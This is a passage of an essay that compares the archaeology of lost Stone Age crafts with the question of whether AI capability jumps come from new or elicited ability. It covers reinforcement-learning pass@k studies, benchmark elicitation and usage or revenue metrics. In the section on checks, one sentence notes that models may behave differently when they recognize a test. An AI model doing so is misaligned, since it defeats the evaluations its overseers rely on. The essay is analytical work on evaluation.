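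Pretraining loss could help separate the possible causes because it does not depend on reinforcement learning, as Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. If Anthropic's capability scores began rising faster in late 2025 but its loss curve did not bend at the same time, training after pretraining would be the more likely source of the gain. If both changed together, nostalgebraist's explanation would be hard to defend. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in December 2026, so outsiders can start to make this comparison. But the comparison would not show whether people or AI systems had devised the improvements in either stage.

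AI's contribution is uncertain because both the total speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain. Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's figures that AI alone is making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. One way to get this number is to take a total speed-up of 2 and raise it to the power of AI's share, 80%, since 2^0.8 is about 1.7. With the same share, a total speed-up of 1.3 gives 1.2, and a total of 3 gives 2.4. If the total is 2 but AI's share is 50%, AI's contribution is a factor of 1.4.

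## Why missing finds do not show missing ability

People who rarely made beads may have been able to make them. Researchers call this the difference between performance and capacity. To turn capacity into performance, people also need know-how, which each generation has to learn from the one before. If the only two bead makers in a band die, the band loses the craft, but the children are as capable of learning it as their grandparents were.

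*Farewell to Behavioural Modernity?* (Sterelny and Hiscock, 2025) gives several reasons why capable people might leave no trace of a skill. People wear ornaments to show strangers who they are, and those in a small, isolated community have little need to do that. New techniques also tend to take a lot of time and effort. When only a few people have mastered a technique, children rarely see it done or get to play with the results, so the skill is hard to pass on.

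In *Inferences from absences*, Sterelny (2025) asks when absence of evidence is evidence of absence, and looks to behavioral ecology, the study of how trade-offs shape behavior, for an answer. By that reasoning, missing beads are evidence that people lacked ability only if beads would have been worth making and would have survived.

### Two industries that came and went

The best-known vanished technologies of the Middle Stone Age are two stone-tool industries from southern Africa, the Still Bay and the Howiesons Poort. Still Bay toolmakers made thin, leaf-like points worked on both faces. Howiesons Poort toolmakers produced small blades with one blunted edge, which they could fix into handles. The engraved ochre and shell beads from Blombos Cave come from Still Bay layers.

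*Late Pleistocene Demography and the Appearance of Modern Human Behavior* (Powell, Shennan and Thomas, 2009) dates the Still Bay and Howiesons Poort industries to roughly 70,000 to 65,000 years ago, but the dates are in dispute. In 2008 Zenobia Jacobs and colleagues used luminescence dating at nine sites to place the Still Bay at about 72,000 to 71,000 years ago and the Howiesons Poort at about 65,000 to 60,000, with a gap of several thousand years between them. Chantal Tribolo and colleagues later dated the Still Bay and the earliest Howiesons Poort at Diepkloof, a South African rock shelter, to more than 100,000 years ago. By their dates, the Howiesons Poort lasted until about 50,000 years ago.

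On the first chronology, these were two short episodes. On the second, one of them was a tradition that lasted some 50,000 years, so "flickering" describes it poorly. Either way, the tradition ended and people in the region went back to plainer tools. Sterelny and Hiscock describe a smaller case from Varsche Rivier, also in South Africa, where early ostrich-eggshell flasks and a distinctive way of heating stone both lasted from about 90,000 to 80,000 years ago. Later finds there resemble those from nearby sites.

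Losses like these are hard to explain by changes in the brain alone. *The acheulean handaxe* points out that a mental upgrade about 100,000 years ago could explain why modern-looking behavior appeared in Africa soon afterward, but not why it disappeared between 75,000 and 60,000 years ago and later returned, unless the people who had the upgrade died out. A change in the brain around 50,000 years ago would come too late to explain the first appearance.

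### How a craft can die out while minds stay the same

Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, worked out how the number of learners could decide whether a difficult craft survives. His model runs like this:

1. Everyone in a new generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the previous one.

2. Most of them fall short. The typical shortfall, α, is larger for crafts that are harder to learn.

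3. The results vary, by an amount that depends on β. Through luck or experiment, a few learners end up better than the person they copied.

4. The next generation copies the best of these learners, and so on.

A larger group is more likely to include somebody who does exceptionally well. With N learners, Henrich's equation is:

change in average skill per generation = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

The first term is the loss from imperfect copying, and the second is the gain from having a good model to copy. (The 0.577 is a mathematical constant from the curve Henrich chose for the learners' results.) Skill grows only if N is greater than e^(α/β − 0.577).

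If bead making has an α of 8 and a β of 1, the threshold is about 1,670 learners. In the table, average skill starts at 10, and a skill of zero means nobody can make beads any more.

| Learners | Change per generation | Skill after 100 generations | Skill after 200 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | −0.045 | 5.5 | 1.0 |
| 1,700 | +0.016 | 11.6 | 13.1 |
| 1,800 | +0.073 | 17.3 | 24.6 |

With 1,600 learners, the craft has almost disappeared after 200 generations, or about 5,000 years, but with 1,800 it flourishes. The decline would be slow for the people living through it, but 5,000 years is within the usual error of a luminescence date for a 75,000-year-old layer, so the change could easily look abrupt to an archaeologist.

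When the number of learners falls, some crafts can vanish while others improve. Henrich considers a fall from 4,000 to 1,000. With the numbers above, bead making would go from gaining 0.87 a generation to losing 0.52. An easier craft, with an α of 6, would keep improving at about half its old rate.

Henrich developed the model to explain Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians had a toolkit of about 24 items, while Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of those and hundreds more. Rocky Cape, a Tasmanian site, had one bone tool for every three stone tools 7,000 years ago, but only one for every 15 stone tools 4,000 years ago. Bone tools then disappeared, though stone tools got slightly better over the same period.

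A harsh climate doesn't seem to account for this. The people of Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, lived in a colder place with similar prey and made bone-tipped arrows in 14 steps with seven tools. Their population was at least twice as large as Tasmania's. Henrich assumes that both peoples had the same mental abilities.

### Groups that learn from each other

Early humans lived in scattered groups, so the number who could learn from one another depended on contact between groups as well as total population. Powell, Shennan and Thomas simulated this by placing groups on a map and letting people move between them. Each simulated learner first copied a parent and then had a chance to improve by copying someone more skilled.

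Once there were more than about 50 groups, adding more made little difference. Density and movement mattered much more. In one simulation, a region with ten times the density of its neighbor kept a higher level of skill for all 100 generations, even though people moved between the two. A tenfold difference in how far people moved had a similar effect. More contact worked like a larger population, and it helped most with the hardest skills.

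This could explain why the supposed modern package appeared at different times in different places. To test this, Powell and colleagues used genetic estimates of past population sizes. Europe had an estimated effective population (roughly, the number of people contributing genes to later generations) of 2,905 when its Upper Paleolithic began 45,000 years ago, or about one person per 3,000 square kilometers. By these estimates, sub-Saharan Africa reached the same density about 101,000 years ago, shortly before many of the early beads and engravings.

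The match is less impressive than it sounds. The 95% interval for the European population runs from 280 to about 15,900, so the critical density could be far from the figure Powell and colleagues used. Their method also predicted modern behavior in southern Asia 52,000 years ago, over 20,000 years before the first evidence they accepted. Most seriously, the genetic estimates included no fall in Africa's population between 70,000 and 40,000 years ago, when the early traditions were missing. Powell and colleagues acknowledged this, but suggested that the method might miss temporary crashes and noted that the climate had worsened around that time.

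Population and technology may also drive each other. *Cultural Innovations and Demographic Change* (Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger, 2009) suggests that better hunting weapons let African populations grow until they overhunted their prey, and then both the populations and their technology collapsed. *Greater than the sum of its parts?* (2017) adds that people invent new things by combining old ones, which makes the number of cultural traits very sensitive to population size. Going from 10 techniques to 12 raises the number of possible pairs from 45 to 66.

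### The case against the population models

*Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (Vaesen, Collard and colleagues, 2016) disputed both the assumptions and the evidence. Studies of small-scale societies suggest that people learn most skills from their parents. In Henrich's model, population size would have no effect on skill if learners copied only their parents or copied whatever most people did. A shrinking group could also spend more time practicing, or accept catching fewer fish.

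They reject the Tasmanian example too. Bone points are the only objects that Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and they were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. Tasmanians went on to make baskets, bark canoes and shell necklaces, which all took more skill. If difficult crafts needed many learners, Tasmanians should have stopped making canoes before they stopped making bone points.

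Vaesen and colleagues then found eight studies that had tested population size alongside at least one rival explanation. Only two supported the prediction that larger populations have more complex culture. One of the two, *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013), shares an author with the critique. It found that, among 40 farming and herding groups, the larger ones had richer and more complex toolkits. But larger societies also have more specialists, such as blacksmiths, who get better through practice, and the study did not control for that.

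Four of the six negative studies found that toolkits varied only with environmental risk. *Expanding the causal menu* (2024) likewise reports that, for hunter-gatherers, risk predicts tool complexity better than population density does. People who may starve if one hunt fails have good reason to make elaborate weapons, while people with reliable food may never make them, however clever they are.

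Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, replied that the critics had misread the models. Henrich had already considered learning from parents. If people copy the best person a proportion p of the time and their parents otherwise, the equation becomes:

change in average skill per generation = p × [−α + β(0.577 + ln N)]

Skill then changes more slowly, but the threshold stays the same. Population size stops mattering only if nobody ever copies a more skilled outsider (p = 0). Aka foragers in central Africa, for example, learn from great hunters outside the family. This is a good answer to the claim that the model needs everybody to copy the best person, but it depends on the assumption that children who copy their parents lose no skill on average. If they do lose some, a craft needs more learners to survive.

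Henrich and colleagues also cite laboratory experiments in which larger or better-connected groups built up more skill, and many other models that reach the same conclusion in different ways. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* (Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes, 2014) found that population had a much weaker effect under a different definition of complexity. Henrich and colleagues reply that even that model produces the effect when learners copy the best person.

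The theory's defenders object that the negative studies counted the people in each group, while the theory concerns everyone who shares information. A band of 50 with many visitors may learn from thousands. The criticism is fair, but it makes the theory harder to refute, since nobody can count the social contacts of people who lived 70,000 years ago. The distances that stone and shells traveled give only a rough idea of how much contact there was.

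Genetic estimates of past population size don't settle the matter. Vaesen and colleagues cite newer estimates in which Africa's population was shrinking when modern behavior appeared there, and Europe's was at a historic low at the start of the Upper Paleolithic. Henrich and colleagues point out that in all such estimates, a change in how much groups mixed can look like a change in population size. Separation between groups affects genetic variety as a larger population would, but affects culture as a smaller one would. An apparent population boom could therefore be a period when groups lost touch with each other and their crafts declined.

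The models show that population size and contact between groups could determine whether a craft survives, but the evidence that they did so in the Middle Stone Age is much weaker. The argument about ability doesn't depend on that evidence. It requires only that people can stop making something without having lost the ability to make it. Both sides accept that Tasmanians stopped making bone points, and neither attributes this to their brains.

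### One record, two possible causes

Henrich's equation also shows why finds alone are not enough to tell a change in minds from a change in population. In the bead example, raising the number of learners from 1,600 to 1,800 adds 0.118 to the change in skill per generation. A mutation that made people slightly better at copying, and so cut α from 8 to 7.882, would add the same amount. Skill would change in the same way in both cases, so the beads would look the same.

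A sudden increase in finds is therefore compatible with minds that had not changed for 100,000 years. A real jump in capacity can also happen without a sudden increase in finds. Suppose there are 1,000 learners and a mutation abruptly cuts α from 9 to 8. The craft keeps declining, by 0.5 a generation instead of 1.5, because 1,000 learners are still too few. Beads become permanent only when the population passes 1,670, perhaps tens of thousands of years later. If some regions reach that number long before others, beads will spread slowly and unevenly, and archaeologists will see a gradual change with no sign of the jump that made it possible.

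The African record is patchy, which Scerri and Will attribute to people with similar minds living under different conditions. This patchiness counts against the idea that modern behavior arrived all at once as a complete package, but it doesn't rule out a sudden mental change at some earlier date. Neither does Shea's finding that stone-working varied widely from the start.

A mutation spreads through the descendants of the people who first had it. Powell and colleagues argue that if one arose just before the Upper Paleolithic, when *Homo sapiens* had already dispersed, it would have had to spread around the world afterward, or some living populations would lack it. Klein avoids part of this difficulty by placing the mutation before the main migration out of Africa. But it would still have had to reach people all over Africa, many of whom had long lived far apart.

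### Evidence from skulls and genes

Since tools and beads cannot settle the question, researchers have looked for traces of the brain. Neubauer, Hublin and Gunz (2018), in *The evolution of modern human brain shape*, scanned the insides of 20 fossil *Homo sapiens* skulls. Brain size was already within today's range 300,000 years ago, but brain shape changed gradually toward the rounded form people have now. That form develops around birth, when the brain is growing fast and forming important connections.

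As recently as 2014, *Functional craniology and brain evolution* described the rounded braincase as a distinct feature of our species, with no known intermediate forms in any extinct species. More fossils and finer measurements have since shown that this apparent jump was a gradual change.

However, the skulls behind this slope leave a gap of 79,000 years. According to Archaeology's *New Thoughts on Human Brain Evolution* (2018), the modern shape appeared between 100,000 and 35,000 years ago. But four of the skulls were 120,000 to 115,000 years old, and the next oldest was only 36,000. A change spread evenly over the gap would leave the same skulls as one that took 5,000 years, and Klein's proposed date falls within it. The study is good evidence that the braincase kept changing long after our species appeared, but it tells us almost nothing about how fast the braincase changed during the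 period that matters most to the dispute.

It is also unclear how the braincase's shape relates to thinking. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology's *Modern human brain organization emerged only recently* (2018) suggests that the organization of the brain, and possibly its function, evolved gradually too. But *The evolution of modern human brain organization*, a researcher's account of the same study, describes casts of the braincase as "mute about internal brain organization". A rounder braincase is one more proxy for ability, and nobody has established that it made people better at learning crafts or using symbols.

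Genes looked more promising for a time. In 2002 geneticists reported signs that a variant of FOXP2, a gene related to language, had spread rapidly in recent human evolution. A useful variant that spreads that fast carries neighboring DNA with it, leaving people unusually alike in that stretch of the genome. But Neanderthals had the variant too, which made a recent spread hard to believe.

In *No Evidence for Recent Selection at FOXP2 among Diverse Human Populations*, Atkinson, Audesse and colleagues (2018) retested this with hundreds of genomes from around the world. They found no sign of recent selection and concluded that the original pattern came from the mix of people in the sample. The best-known genetic evidence for a late change in the mind was thus a measurement artifact, produced in much the same way as the European bias in archaeology.

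Other genes remain candidates. *The evolutionary history of genes involved in spoken and written language* (2016) reports signs of selection in several genes linked to language impairment and dyslexia. All of this selection happened after our ancestors separated from those of the Neanderthals, but that could have been at any time over several hundred thousand years. To support Klein, geneticists would need to find a variant that affects how the brain works and date its spread to around 50,000 years ago, in a sample that includes many African populations.

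## Whether a jump is new ability or better use of old ability

AI models can have abilities that they rarely show, just as people in the Middle Stone Age may have been able to make beads but seldom made them. When a new model scores far above its predecessor, its developers may have added an ability or found a way to make better use of an existing one.

A trained model is a fixed set of numbers, called weights, but its score also depends on how people run it. A model may fail a problem because it cannot run code, because it wasn't prompted to check its work, or because it reached a limit on how much it could write. Removing any of these obstacles can raise the score without changing the weights. A little further training changes the weights but can also remove an obstacle, as when practice with multiple-choice questions raised older models' MMLU scores.

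### Different scores from the same weights

Some of these effects are as large as the gap between generations of models. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) quotes scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-Bench Verified of 33% with light elicitation and 62.2% with heavy elicitation.

Part of the difference between two scores can come from the scaffold, the program that gives a model its tools and passes the results back to it. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that GPT-4o completed 10 of 15 customer-service tasks with one scaffold and 6 with another. But when the researchers reran Claude Sonnet 4.6 with nothing changed, its score rose from 11 tasks to 13, so luck could explain much of the four-task gap between scaffolds.

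The choice of scaffold sometimes hardly affects whether a model succeeds. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) compared three models under three scaffolds on 642 programming tasks, and the scaffold accounted for only 0.3% of the variation in success. It had more effect on token use, with one model, Kimi K3, using twice as many tokens per solved task with one scaffold as with another.

More computing time per answer can also help a lot or hardly at all. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six leading models far more tokens than testers usually allow. They also let the models submit many answers and gave credit if any was correct.

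| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure is rough because it comes from only 12 problems. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when the models got feedback on whether each answer was right and 8.3 points when they did not, so part of the larger gain came from being able to guess again.

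### Success over many attempts

Reasoning models are the most important case. To make one, developers usually start with a base model and apply reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to each problem, and training makes the correct ones more probable and the wrong ones less probable. If every answer is wrong, training with a simple right-or-wrong reward has no correct answer to make more probable. This raises the suspicion that reinforcement learning only makes a model give more often the answers it could already give.

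Researchers test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts and 92% in 256. Researchers estimate pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, from a batch of attempts. If 2 of 10 attempts succeed, there are 120 ways to pick three of the ten, and 56 of those contain no success. Pass@3 is therefore 1 − 56/120, or 53%.

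Suppose a test has 100 problems. The base model has a 10% chance of solving each of 90 problems per attempt and no chance of solving the other 10. After reinforcement learning, it has a 50% chance per attempt on each of 80 problems and no chance on the other 20.

| Attempts per problem | 1 | 4 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9% | 31% | 59% | 90% |
| After reinforcement learning | 40% | 75% | 80% | 80% |

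The trained model is more than four times as good on the first attempt, yet the base model can eventually solve more problems.

### Evidence that the ability was already there

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models won when each had one attempt, but their base models caught up or overtook them after tens or hundreds. In one experiment, the researchers tested a model at several points in its training, using math problems it had not trained on:

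| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On a 30-problem math competition, the same base model solved 23 problems, including all 19 that a different trained version of it solved. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' success. The researchers read the correct answers to the hardest solvable questions on an easier test and found at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 questions the base model had solved.

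Longer training did not reverse the result. NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes training one small model for about 16,000 hours of processor time on mathematics, programming, science, puzzles and following instructions. The model's first-attempt score on logic puzzles rose by 54.8 points. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) tested models from the same series with 1,024 to 16,384 attempts per question. One solved 48 questions that its base model never solved, but failed on 175 that the base model solved. On hard graph-coloring puzzles, the trained model succeeded on a single attempt 96% of the time, compared with 12% for the base model. With 2,048 attempts, both models solved every puzzle.

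*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 trained models with the models they started from. On any test, a net gain of at most 2.1 points came from problems where the starting model had finished all eight attempts and got every one wrong. But all 20 started from models that already reasoned at length, so the study provides little evidence about the original step from ordinary models to reasoning models.

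### Tasks that the base model never solved

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, found the opposite with puzzles in a programming language they had invented. The base model made 128 attempts at each of 100 test puzzles and solved none. If the puzzles were equally hard, 12,800 failures would mean that the model's chance of success per attempt was probably below one in 4,000.

The model learned nothing when the researchers rewarded only complete solutions, because it never produced one. So they began by giving partial credit for each test case that a program passed, then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 more steps, the model still solved fewer than 1% of puzzles. Its success rate then rose sharply, and it eventually solved the whole test set.

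This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can create a skill that was practically absent before. *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) reports a similar but weaker result on mazes. On mazes with at least five steps and two turns, a model that reads images never succeeded in up to 512 attempts, while its trained version solved about 10% of two-turn mazes.

Reinforcement learning may also add more ability when a model can use tools. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions that required two searches, where the second depended on what the first had found. With one attempt per question, the trained model did slightly worse than its base model, 33.5% against 36.3%. With 64 attempts, it solved 81 of 100 questions against 77, including five that the base model missed, and missed one that the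 base model solved. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time, so this is weak evidence.

The two sets of experiments differ most in how familiar the tasks were. Yue and colleagues mainly used standard mathematics and programming tasks, which are very familiar to base models. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) varied familiarity directly by training tiny models from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems. The models first learned from problems with 2 to 10 operations. Reinforcement learning on problems of that length improved first-attempt scores on them but never pass@128. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 on problems beyond the original range by up to 42%.

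Reinforcement learning therefore seems to add most just beyond what a model can already do, though it may still need something to start from. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that even when a model could solve small problems separately, reinforcement learning improved its ability to chain them together only if earlier training had included some chains.

A falling pass@256 also doesn't prove that a model learned nothing new. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out that a model with a one-in-eight chance of solving a problem on each attempt is almost certain to solve it within 256 attempts. Further training on that problem can hardly raise pass@256, but it can make the model's answers less varied, so that it fails other problems it used to solve. In their experiment, the trained model solved some problems that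 the base model had failed 256 times, but failed a larger number that the base model had solved.

The amount of training may matter too, though the evidence conflicts. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning first narrows the range of problems a model can solve and later widens it. Wu and colleagues saw the reverse on two math tests, where the model could solve more problems partway through training but fewer at the end than at the start.

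Nearly all these experiments used models with 32 billion parameters or fewer. They show what reinforcement learning can do, but they cannot show how much of the jump in OpenAI's or Anthropic's reasoning models was new ability.

### Why the answer depends on the question

For someone using a model, a newly reliable skill is a real jump wherever it came from. On a job as hard as solving ten graph-coloring puzzles in a row, raising the success rate per puzzle from 12% to 96% raises the chance of finishing the job from less than one in a billion to about two-thirds. The base model's hidden ability is useful only if something can pick out the right answer among thousands of wrong ones, which a computer can do for many programming tasks but not for a business plan.

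The source of a gain matters to forecasters because latent ability can run out. For example, a base model might score 10% on a test but be able to reach 70% if training brought out all of its existing ability. If each round of reinforcement learning closes half of the remaining gap, the score rises from 10% to 40%, then 55%, then 62.5%. A forecaster who assumed that every round would add 30 points, as the first did, would expect 100% after the third.

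By this measure, the model that Yue and colleagues followed still had a lot of unused ability. On the unfamiliar problems, its base model had a gap of 59 points between pass@1 and pass@256, and training had closed only 18 of those points. Developers can also add to a model's unused ability by training a better base model or by distilling from a stronger model. Yue and colleagues found that distillation, unlike reinforcement learning, clearly increased the number of problems a model could solve.

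A plateau also doesn't show that a model has no unused ability left. In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) took a model that had stopped improving after 3,000 training steps, with 16 attempts at each problem per step. When they raised the number of attempts to 512, the model began to improve again.

Reasoning models have kept improving faster than other models since 2024, which suggests that developers did not just use up a small stock of unused ability. The trend is consistent with a large stock, one that is replenished, or the creation of new skills, and these have different implications for how long it will last.

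### Checks on a new model's lead

The most basic check is to give both models the same amount of computation, not just the same number of attempts. If a reasoning model writes 20,000 tokens per answer and its base model writes 1,000, the base model could make 20 attempts with about the same computation. A low token limit can also mislead, because a model may run out of tokens before it answers. Yang picked out problems on which reinforcement learning had helped at a limit of about 4,000 tokens. At that limit, the trained models got 68% right and their starting models got 44%. With 64,000 tokens, the starting models got 80%.

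Comparing models at a single budget can also hide progress. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models often made better use of very large budgets, so they recommend comparing models over a wide range of budgets. They compared three generations of models from Anthropic and three from OpenAI this way, using the same scaffold for all of them. On all five main benchmarks, the newer models solved more tasks in at least two separate runs. More generous testing cannot explain that gain, although the shared scaffold may have suited the newer models better.

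Testers should also rerun the old model with the new model's tools. Suppose a developer announces that its score has risen from 40% to 70%, and the four possible combinations look like this:

| | Old tools | New tools |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40% | 55% |
| New model | 50% | 70% |

Of the 30-point gain, the tools alone add 15 points and the new model alone adds 10. The other 5 appear only when the two are combined, perhaps because the new model uses the tools better. A graph of announced scores would show all 30 points as the model's gain.

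New tools can use more computing, so this check also needs equal computing budgets. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), ranking the scaffolds by their score on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark gave the same order as ranking them by how much they cost to run. The extra computing may have caused the gains, but a more successful agent also uses more computing because it gets further into a task and has more work to do.

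Finally, several teams should try independently to get the old model to do what the new one does. One success proves that the old model had the ability, but repeated failures only make it less likely. If each team has an even chance of finding a setup that works, three teams will all miss it one time in eight, and more often if they copy one another's prompts and tools. Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test, so even a thorough search can misjudge their abilities.

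## Usage, revenue and work output as evidence of capability

Besides testing models, researchers can look at what happens when people use them for real work. Customers pay for models, employees run them all day, and companies count the code and finished tasks that result. But revenue, usage and output depend on people's choices as well as the model's capability, much as the survival of crafts among early humans may have depended on the size of their groups.

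| Trace | What it records | What else moves it | Rough delay after a better model arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | What customers paid | Prices, competition, supply of computing power | Months |
| Users and tokens | How many people use a model and how much it writes | Wider adoption, longer answers, several agents at once | Days to months |
| Code output | Lines added to a company's software | Wordier code, code of little value | Days to weeks |
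| Staff surveys | What people believe about their own productivity | Enthusiasm, memory, wording of the question | Little |
| Internal task lengths | Success on work that employees give to agents | Which tasks they choose, who estimates the length | Weeks |

### Revenue

Benjamin Todd calls revenue his favorite benchmark because it is the hardest to game. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, he added up the revenue of the leading AI companies, leaving out Google because its AI income is hard to separate from its other income. The total grew by a factor of 3.2 in 2024, a factor of 4.7 in 2025, and an annualized factor of 8 in early 2026.

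That looks like an acceleration. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, and Anthropic was becoming a larger share of the total. Two invented companies with constant growth rates produce much the same pattern:

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First company (triples every year) | 100 | 300 | 900 | 2,700 | 8,100 |
| Second company (grows tenfold every year) | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
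| Total | 110 | 400 | 1,900 | 12,700 | 108,100 |
| Growth of the total | | 3.6× | 4.8× | 6.7× | 8.5× |

The total's growth rate is an average of 3 and 10, weighted by each company's share at the start of the year. It rises toward 10 as the second company's share grows, but it can never exceed 10. The total really does grow faster, so a forecaster who assumed a constant rate of 3.6 would badly underestimate it, but it would also be wrong to expect the rate to rise without limit.

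Todd asked whether Anthropic would keep growing tenfold a year once it had most of the market or slow to OpenAI's pace. Anthropic's revenue tripled in the first three months of 2026, a pace that would multiply it 81-fold in a year. Todd thought the company could not sustain this because there was too little computing power.

Even if Anthropic's growth slowed to OpenAI's pace, that would be poor evidence about its models' capability. A company can run short of computing power or new customers while its models keep getting better. A jump in capability may also not show up in revenue at first. For example, most customers could not buy Claude Mythos Preview when Anthropic announced it in April.

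Todd notes that competition from open models can keep prices well below what the work is worth, so revenue may understate a gain in capability. He also tracked the cost of renting AI chips, which had usually fallen by about 30% a year but then rose by 30% in four months. More valuable AI work could cause such a rise, but so could a shortage of chips.

### Users and tokens

Usage responds faster than revenue but is even harder to interpret. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz et al., 2026) studied Codex, OpenAI's tool for giving multi-step tasks to AI agents. Its active users increased more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, with the fastest growth outside the tool's original audience of software developers. That growth may not reflect a recent jump in capability, because a tool can spread to new professions long after it becomes good enough for them.

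Token output grew even faster. In June 2026 the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as many output tokens a month as in November 2025, while employees in legal roles generated 13 times as many. Both groups had access to OpenAI's models, so much of the difference must come from the work and how people organized it. More than 10% of Codex users ran at least three agents at once at some point each week. An agent that gets stuck and retries for an hour also generates more tokens than one that succeeds immediately.

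OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) valued the median researcher's daily use in mid-August at just over $600, based on the prices outside customers pay. By October the figure was $2,400, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Possible reasons, according to OpenAI, include more activity, a switch to more expensive models and changes in how the models and their scaffolds behave.

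Use of a model can even fall because it has become more capable. On August 7, early evidence suggested that OpenAI's Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, so the company restricted it to more secure computer systems. Computing power for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59% in the following week. Researchers moved much of that computing power to other models, and total use hardly changed.

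### Eight times as much code

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day as they had in 2024, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the merged code, up from a few percent before February 2025. Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality.

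Even if every line of code were as useful as before, writing eight times as much code would not make research eight times faster, because coding is only part of the job. Suppose a researcher spends four hours a day coding and four hours choosing experiments and interpreting results, and that every project needs both kinds of work in fixed proportions. If coding became instant, the researcher could spend all eight hours on the other work and finish twice as many projects, which would take only twice as much code.

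Anthropic's staff did merge eight times as much code, so some part of that example must not apply to them. The extra code may partly replace other work, as when someone tries ten ideas instead of thinking hard about which one to try, or much of it may add little.

Kwa (2026), writing at METR, began with the first possibility. He used a standard economic formula in which code and other work can partly replace each other:

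research output = (code)^β × (other work)^(1−β)

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI, which Kwa took to be half. If code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.83.

This answer changes little if code is a better or worse substitute for other work. If it is a poor substitute, people shift time from coding to everything else, so they must be coding about 23 times as fast to produce eight times as much code, and output rises to 2.75 times its old level. If it is a good substitute, they spend 83% of their time coding at 4.8 times the old speed, and output rises to 2.91 times its old level. Anthropic could help outsiders tell which case applies by publishing how much time its researchers now spend coding.

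Research also needs computing power, which more productive researchers do not automatically get. Kwa borrowed Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that the pace of AI research depends on researchers' output to the power 0.55. With computing power unchanged, a 2.83-fold gain in their output makes research 1.77 times as fast. Less favorable assumptions about the code reduce that further:

| Assumption | Increase in useful code | Increase in researchers' output | Increase in the pace of research |
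|---|---|---|---|
| Every line is as useful as before | 8× | 2.8× | 1.8× |
| AI needs 1.83 times as many lines for the same job | 4.4× | 2.1× | 1.5× |
| Half of what remains is also nearly worthless | 2.2× | 1.5× | 1.2× |

The 1.83 is Kwa's rough estimate, from a trial in which developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. The last row is purely illustrative, but Kwa gives examples of such code from METR that staff would never have written by hand, including a program that diagrams how a project's tasks depend on one another.

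Kwa still thinks researchers' output has probably more than doubled, though he notes that others at METR disagree. He points out that code per person was 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025, 5.8 times in the next quarter and 8 times in the quarter after that. The newest models do not seem much wordier than their predecessors, so wordiness is unlikely to explain most of the later rise. Code per person rose fastest around the time staff got Mythos Preview. That timing is consistent with a real jump in the model's capability, but also with people learning to trust agents with larger jobs.

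Comparing code with finished products is more revealing. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (2026) describes a study by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang, who found that AI use increased lines of code more than tenfold but software releases far less. The essay also notes that there has been no surge of new economics papers in online archives. Either the other steps in finishing a product are limiting output, or much of the code didn't matter.

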